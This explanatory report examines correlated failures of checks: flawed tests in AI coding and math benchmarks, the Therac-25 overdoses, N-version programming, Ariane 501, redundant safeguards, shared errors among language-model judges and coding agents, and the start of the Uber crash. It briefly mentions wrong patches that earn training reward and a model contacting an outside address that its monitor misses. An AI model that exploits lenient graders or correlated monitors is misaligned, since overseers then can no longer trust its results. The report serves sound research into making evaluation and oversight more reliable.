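The rankings are therefore most reliable when systems make similar kinds of mistakes and their scores are far apart. The top five systems on SWE-bench Verified were within 2.4 percentage points of each other, but the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered their scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points. The original tests could separate a strong system from a weak one, but they could not show which of the five was best. FrontierMath's rankings were more stable. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly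 similar.

If a safety decision depends on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, testers need to know s itself, not just a correct ranking, so they have to measure r and f.

Some subjects allow much stricter automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 mathematical problems that a model must solve in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean checks every step, so a wrong proof should not pass. People still have to check that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and Epoch warned that errors might remain.

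### Why the faults went unnoticed

Neither kind of error looks unusual in the results. A wrong patch that passes looks like a success, so testers have little reason to read it, and a correct patch that fails looks like an ordinary failure on a test meant to be hard.

Unfair problems were especially hard to notice when scores were low. At FrontierMath's launch, every model solved less than 2% of the problems, so a wrong answer key barely affected their scores. Unfair problems began to limit scores only when models could solve most of the fair ones. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed near 80%. Lenient tests produce no such plateau because they let scores keep rising, as people expect when models improve.

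Earlier reviews also gave people reason to trust the benchmarks. Experts had screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had reviewed FrontierMath. SWE-bench Pro's greater difficulty counted in its favor, but did not show that its tests were good. Just over a week after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, the *SWE-ABS* preprint reported that stronger tests lowered scores on a sample of it by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation four months later. A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* described an informal audit of the whole benchmark, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

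Some checks on a scoring program take little effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes running an agent that only repeats the instructions, so any point it earns reveals a fault in the scoring. It also recommends running stronger tests on the stored patches of every system, including older ones, because one system's new score can't be compared with the others' old scores. Testers can estimate r by submitting patches they know to be wrong, and f by submitting correct patches that differ from the developer's.

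These methods need answers that somebody has already judged correctly. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that some tasks have too few of them. It reports 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of problems for training coding models. The researchers kept a new test only if it accepted the other passing patches for the same task that they had not found to be wrong. The tests they kept caught 264 of the 484. They could add no test for 81 tasks, usually because every passing patch except the developer's own was wrong, so they had no other correct patch to check whether a new test was too strict. A model that trains on those tasks can still be rewarded for a wrong patch.

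## The Therac-25 radiation machine and its missing interlocks

Faulty checks can harm people as well as give an AI model the wrong mark. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they let the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdose six people in the United States and Canada. Nobody held an official inquiry into the whole series, and much of what outsiders know comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which drew on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not see the manufacturer's internal records and had to infer much about how the company developed the software.

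### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to destroy tumours. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electron beam to a safe concentration before it reached the patient. For deeper ones, the machine fired the electrons at a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment.

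A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, called field light, in which the operator used a mirror and a lamp to line up the patient while the beam was off. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated beam could hit the patient. Three switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, and the software controlled whether the beam could come on.

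### Why the manufacturer left out the interlocks

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had worked with a French company on an earlier machine, the Therac-20. They based it on a model that hospitals already used without a computer, so the software only added convenience. The Therac-20 kept its interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. It also had separate circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread and kept the beam from turning on if the software had set it up dangerously.

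AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Since the computer could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protections. Leveson and Turner saw this as part of a trend in which companies judged hardware backups not worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

One person wrote the software over several years and left little documentation. AECL based it on code from a still older machine, the Therac-6, and reused routines from the Therac-20. The company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

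The same manager told hospitals that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have been weak evidence because, by the same reasoning as for 300 clean evaluation runs, the software could still have failed as often as once every 900 hours.

### The fast edit and the counter

Investigators traced three of the overdoses to two separate software faults. The fast edit caused both accidents in Tyler, Texas:

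1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, filled in the rest of the form and reached the bottom of the screen.
2. The software looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds had passed.
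4. The software looked for edits only during the first part of the magnet adjustment, so it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. Another part of the program did read the change, and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the message "beam ready". When the operator started the treatment, the machine fired a beam at X-ray strength with no X-ray target or filter in its path.

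The counter fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the software ran a routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. A nonzero value made another part of the program check the turntable. But the counter had a maximum of 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable still in the field-light position. AECL corrected this by having the software set the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

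Ordinary testing could easily have missed both faults. A tester who typed slowly would never trigger the fault that required a fast edit. If the counter fault depended only on timing, a tester who gave the command at random moments would trigger it about once in 256 attempts, and would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it in 100 attempts.

### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimates below are uncertain because clinics that recreated the faults measured very different doses.

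| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of her cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No estimate | Chronic ulcer, surgery and minor disability | Unknown |
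| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; the patient died of complications five months later | Fast edit |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain injury; the patient died three weeks later | Fast edit |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | The patient, who had terminal cancer, died of complications in April | Counter |

Patients noticed the overdoses first. In Marietta, a woman told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

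Hospitals could not easily see a pattern. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. After the March accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked AECL about other overdoses. By his account, its staff said they knew of none, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury and the Marietta patient had sued it four months earlier. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed the second Tyler patient.

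Hager then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could reproduce the fault. He needed some practice to edit fast enough. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until he told them that the editing had to be fast.

### Alarms that operators learned to pass over

In Tyler, the machine detected that something was wrong and cut off the beam, but only after three high readings in a row. These took about 0.3 seconds, which was long enough to deliver the overdose. The machine then displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine listed only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

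During the March accident, the dose display wrongly indicated an underdose. It showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the beam had overloaded the sensors that measured the dose. The software treated the event as a minor "pause", so the operator pressed a single key to continue, as she usually did. The machine fired again while the patient was getting up to look for help. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. In Hamilton, the display had shown "no dose", and the operator had kept trying until the fifth pause forced a full stop.

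Operators understandably continued treatment after malfunctions. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. At that rate, an operator would see 1,000 in five working weeks. If one of them accompanied an overdose, pressing the key to continue would be harmless the other 999 times. The manuals did not explain the malfunction codes or warn that they could indicate danger, and one operator testified that her instructors had told her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

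Operators had no way to tell the dangerous message from the harmless ones, so being more careful could not have solved this problem. The machine needed to stop when the dose was uncertain. Canada's radiation regulator had asked for that in November 1985, before either Tyler accident. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three, which would still have allowed the second burst in March.

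### Tiny probabilities without the software

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. The analysis included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances.

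The fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. AECL justified neither number in its report. If the second number meant failures per hour, AECL would have needed about 750 million failure-free hours of testing to support it, or roughly 86,000 years on one machine. The fast edit later triggered a design error that the analysis had excluded, which left the machine in something very close to a wrong mode, with X-ray settings and the turntable in the electron position.

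After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected that one of the turntable switches had briefly failed. It could not reproduce the failure and told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. It still redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

Such a claim depends on how much of the risk came from the switch. If the switch accounted for a share a of the original risk, and the redesign made switch failures 100,000 times rarer, then

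remaining risk = original risk × (1 − a + a/100,000).

If the switch had caused 99% of the risk, the redesign would have made the machine only about 100 times safer. If the cause was software, the redesign might have changed almost nothing. Leveson and Turner thought software was the more likely cause, because the injury and the machine's behaviour at Hamilton resembled those in the second Yakima accident.

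The number affected how people responded to the next injury. When a Yakima patient developed an unexplained striped burn in December 1985, the hospital's staff considered possible causes including her heating pad and chemotherapy. Their physicist later wrote that, after such a large improvement in safety, they had not believed the machine could malfunction. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, and did not recognise the injury as an overdose until the machine burned a second patient there a year later.

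AECL also had a simpler option that did not depend on finding the cause. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor to confirm the turntable's position without relying on the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL did not install one at the time.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine began blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers, as often as three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, investigated and found that the blown fuses coincided with certain unusual ways of editing the treatment form. The cause was the same software error that had killed the patients in Tyler.

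On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam off. Its record therefore showed that the machine as a whole was safe, but revealed little about the software. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam in a share p of treatments, and the interlocks fail to stop it in a share q of those cases. Then

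P(injury) = p × q.

In this example, q is one in 10,000, good software makes the error once in a million treatments, and bad software makes it once in 1,000.

| Expected result over 100,000 treatments | Good software | Bad software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no injuries with interlocks | 99.999% | 99.0% |
| Times the interlocks have to act | 0.1 | 100 |
| Dangerous beams if the interlocks are removed | 0.1 | 100 |

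An injury-free record is almost equally likely in both cases, so it provides almost no evidence about which software the machine has. How often the interlocks act does distinguish the two cases. Blown fuses in Chicago had provided that evidence ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had connected them to a software error until Borger investigated.

Before engineers reuse a component or remove a safeguard, they should find out how often the safeguard has acted and why. If nobody has recorded that, even a long clean history is little evidence that the component is safe.

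The Therac-25 also built up a good record of its own, which was better evidence because this machine lacked the interlocks. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, wrote that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL confused this reliability with safety. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years. But the fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice, so earlier treatments entered by slower typists did not show what would happen when she sped up.

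### What regulators and standards now ask for

In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final repair plan, issued that July, added a circuit that could shut off the beam after one excessive pulse without relying on the software. It also added the separate turntable sensor and a way to block the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position. Operators now had to re-enter the whole treatment after any dose-related interruption, and AECL replaced the numbered codes with clearer messages.

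AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most critical code. The consultant found no path through the beam-spreading and energy-selection functions that would cause a malfunction, but the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection could not provide much confidence in them. AECL therefore gave both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Edward Miller of the FDA would not say that AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results if any remained.

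Hospitals had reached a similar view. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock. AECL called it redundant, but other users disagreed.

Medical software now has an international standard, IEC 62304, first published in 2006. It requires manufacturers to analyse how software could contribute to a hazardous situation, choose measures to control the risk, verify that they work, and reassess the risks when the software changes. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* explains that the standard sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt a patient. For this classification, manufacturers must assume a software failure probability of 1, whereas AECL's fault tree in effect assumed that design errors would never cause a failure.

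This assumption applies only to choosing the class, a limit that manufacturers tend to overlook, according to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. Under the draft second edition, manufacturers would assess whether a failure could still create an unacceptable risk after accounting for protection outside the software. This gives them a reason to add independent safeguards. The institute says the new edition may not appear until 2029.

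IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) amended the standard to add requirements for "legacy software", which manufacturers still sell without enough evidence that they developed it to the current standard. AECL's undocumented routines would have raised the same concern.

### Which parts belong to the 1980s

Parts of the Therac-25 case reflect methods that are now obsolete. The programmer wrote in a low-level language and built a custom operating system, in which different tasks could change the same data without proper coordination. The computer had too little memory to keep a detailed log for investigators. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) notes that such logs are now common, and that the harder problem is spotting a growing danger in all the data. US law has also changed, and since 1990 it has required hospitals to report such incidents.

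Leveson found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, or letting software control the interlocks that remained. She had also reviewed newer systems that let an operator switch off an alarm without leaving any sign of it for the next person. She reported that before every software-related accident she had studied, a probabilistic assessment had persuaded decision-makers that it could not happen.

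Leveson offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme as an alternative. It bases its decisions on observations, measurements and tests that others can verify, and does not accept predicted probabilities. The navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. That is strong evidence for the programme as a whole, but, as with the Therac-20, the record doesn't show which part prevented losses, so it cannot prove that excluding probabilities did.

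The Therac-25 is also unusual among software accidents because its faults were coding errors. According to Leveson, nearly all others come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but the specification is unsafe. Better programming would not prevent those accidents. An independent interlock can, but only if someone has recognised the dangerous condition and built the interlock to block it.

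## Independent programs that failed on the same inputs

The hardware that AECL finally added to the Therac-25 could stop a dangerous beam whatever the software did. Engineers who add a second check similarly hope it will catch what the first misses. The miss rates of independent checks multiply, so two checks that each miss 10% of failures together miss only 1%, three miss 0.1%, and nine miss one failure in a billion. If all checks were independent, enough mediocre ones could replace a good one.

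The calculation works only if the second check is as likely to catch a failure the first one missed as any other failure. Duplicate hardware can come close to this, because physical parts wear out at different times. The NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same is not automatically true of software, which fails because of design mistakes.

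### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles proposed N-version programming, which uses redundancy to guard against programming mistakes. Several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable and need less testing. One proposal suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

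Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that these arguments all relied on the assumption that separately written programs rarely fail together, which no experiment had properly tested.

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It produced 241 true-or-false results for each input. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email to avoid giving informal hints. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each program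 because a common set might have filtered out the faults the researchers wanted to count.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

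To test independence, the researchers used each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. The chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇). If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, then

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Over a million inputs, this formula predicts about 126 shared failures, but there were 1,255, about ten times as many. The standard deviation expected by chance is about 11, so the result was 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction. Anything more than 2.33 standard deviations above it would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

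Most of the shared failures involved two or three programs, but eight programs failed on each of two inputs. Programs written in different places also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although it failed on only 936 inputs in total. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have shared any.

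About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one example, the students had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They could measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

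### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students objected that the experiment had measured careless classroom programming rather than N-version programming. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first report.

Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. In an earlier UCLA experiment, the average was 27%, though Knight and Leveson conceded that its inputs might have been deliberately difficult. The shared failures are therefore hard to blame on poor programs. The critics' main counterexample was a later UCLA experiment, which found few identical faults among six versions but did not test for independence. Two different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults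 can't establish whether the programs fail independently. NASA tested another 20 programs for independence, with one of the critics on the team, and also rejected it.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, the computer can at least detect that they disagree. This is very useful in a system that can stop safely, like the Gothenburg railway, where a disagreement turned the signals red, but much less useful in one that has to keep working. Knight and Leveson also repeated their vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result was either true or false, so a wrong majority on any of them meant that most of the programs had given the same wrong answer.

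The reply acknowledged that redundancy helped. Groups of three programs that voted on the output failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. But if the programs had failed independently at the same average individual rate, the groups would have failed on only about 0.00015% of inputs, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than twentyfold.

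Wrongly assuming that programs fail independently is especially serious in aviation, where regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, because programs could fail together too rarely for any practical test to detect but still far more often than regulators accept.

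Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not generalize, because they had used one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They thought N-version programming might still be useful, but nobody had shown that it was a better use of money than more testing or mathematical proof.

### Some failures are hard for everyone

In 1985, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA published an explanation for why independently written programs fail on the same inputs. Their model predicts shared failures even when every programmer works alone, because some inputs are harder than others.

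Let h be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a separately written program will fail on it. If E is the average over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[h], and two programs both fail with probability

E[h²] = (E[h])² + Var(h).

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of h, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when they were developed separately.

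The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose one failure in ten is hard to notice, and each check misses it 82% of the time. Each check misses only 2% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still

0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%.

Two checks both miss a failure with probability 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², which is about 6.8%.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if one failure in ten is hard |
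|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.4% |

It would take 12 of these checks to catch more failures than two independent ones. The first check catches nearly all the easy failures, so 82% of the failures it misses are hard, and the second check is also bad at catching hard ones. If a tester tried the checks only on easy failures, each would appear to catch 98% of failures, and the pair nearly all of them.

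Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose one failure in ten is hard only for check A, another one in ten is hard only for check B, and each check still misses 82% of the failures that are hard for it and 2% of the rest. Each check misses 10% overall, but both miss the same failure only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A second check is therefore most valuable if it catches the failures that the first is likely to miss.

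### Ariane 501 and its identical backup

Two copies of the same program fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second copy provides no protection against a design fault.

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, both running the same software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup. About 37 seconds into the flight, both units shut down. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself.

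The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to software that tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, which flew a different path and did not build up horizontal speed so quickly. The backup unit had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds before the active one, so the computer could not switch to it.

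The calculation that failed did nothing useful after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running for a while in case the countdown paused late, and engineers kept it in Ariane 5, which did not need it. They had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values could not grow too large.

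Neither unit had a hardware fault when it shut down. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a unit and using the spare makes sense when a part has broken, but here a software error led to both units being switched off in turn. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

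A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem, but the unit's specification did not include the new flight path. In the full flight simulations, engineers replaced both units with software models. The simulations therefore covered how the rocket would respond if a unit failed, but not whether the two real units would fail together.

Copied code is only one source of common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. The AI developers that used Irregular's test networks shared a supplier.

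### How an added safeguard can make things worse

On Ariane 5, the rule that shut down both units was part of the backup scheme. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that such problems are common. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings involving US nuclear weapons, he described how the Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. If the base lost contact, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in an attack.

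In a 2004 paper on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways more protection can backfire. An added safeguard can introduce a new failure that brings down the whole system. People may do less because they expect somebody else to act. An organisation may take greater risks because it feels safer, for example by running a machine faster.

A little neglect can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, two who work independently and just as carefully miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and starts to miss 32%, the pair misses 0.32², or just over 10%, and the organisation pays two reviewers for the protection of one. Something similar happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when staff who expected a run to stop automatically were unsure whether it should still be going.

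Sagan was arguing partly against a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied "high-reliability organisations". Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues had observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, where people did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They found that overlapping responsibility could work well. On a carrier's deck, several people watched each landing, and even junior sailors could call it off. Crews trained constantly, and officers praised people who reported their own mistakes. The group's answer to Sagan is that extra checks need not make people careless if the organisation works hard to keep them alert.

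The two views are largely compatible, since a well-run organisation would try to prevent the problems Sagan describes. They differ mainly on how often organisations succeed. The Berkeley researchers chose places with good records, so their work shows that success is possible but not how common it is. Carrier crews also get feedback from many landings a day, while people who guard against a rare event get much less practice and may not find out that they have become careless.

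### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers often ask one language model to check another, or have several vote on an answer. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested whether a model from another company provides an independent check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time. In the other set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, like those in FrontierMath, because models that agree on the right answer to such a question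 would count as sharing an error.

The overlap was even higher in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

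Errors also overlap in tasks that require judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The errors of human forecasters usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

Correlation limits how much a larger panel can add. By a standard approximation, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth

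n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No panel of this kind, however large, could be worth more than five. The measurements fit this pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judge models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only two to two and a half. If ten out of ten models approve an answer, a tester has much less evidence than the number suggests.

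Kim and colleagues also showed that a model judging other models marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. This gives weaker models scores that are too high, and better models lose marks for correct answers that the judge would have got wrong. Suppose a judge gets wrong half of the questions that another model misses. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, the judge approves 30% of the other model's wrong answers. If they chose at random among three wrong options, it would approve 17%.

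### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The excess was smaller than in 1986, and 27 programs never failed. But of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, although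 Knight and Leveson had not attributed any of the shared faults in their own experiment to it.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average would have been about 173 with no voting. Voting protects against a single bad program, which is a real benefit when nobody knows in advance which one it is. It helped much less with the shared mistake. Almost a third of the groups still failed, some on 419 inputs.

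### Which differences reduce the overlap

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways to make AI-written programs differ. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They then calculated how much of the benefit expected from independent failures remained when five programs voted. The table combines their results with those of two other studies.

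| What testers change | Measure | Result when it is the same | Result when it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Share of the ideal benefit from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | Share of the ideal benefit from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | Share of the ideal benefit from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 42% | 44% |
| Developer | Agreement on wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | 2 to 7 percentage points higher | Baseline |
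| Only the random seed used in training | Correlation of errors (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Not applicable | 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 for different models |

Using different models helped most, but it gave less than half the benefit that independence would have given. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to handle, where a second program would often be most useful.

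The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, one of which may be especially tempting, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Most models in both studies are also well behind current ones, so a tester can't tell from these results whether better models will make more independent checks.

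Littlewood and Miller's reasoning suggests adding a check that works differently from the first. A program that tests code by running it does not depend on a language model's opinion of the code, though its tests may have gaps. A network log records whether a model contacted an outside address, even if the model and its monitor both treat the internet as simulated. Knight and Leveson made a similar recommendation in 1986, noting that hardware designers look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make backups different.

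Testers can also measure the overlap directly before they add another check. They run both checks on the same known failures and count how many of the first check's misses the second catches. In the example with hard and easy failures, the second check catches 90% of all failures but only 32% of those the first missed.

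## Uber's fatal test drive and the study of automation complacency

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but neither it nor the operator in the driver's seat braked in that time. When it tested cars on public roads, Uber relied on the operator and the software working so differently that they would rarely miss the same hazard.

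The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and camera footage to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and did not look up again until about one second before it.

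| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle, again stationary |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
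| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, stationary at first and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
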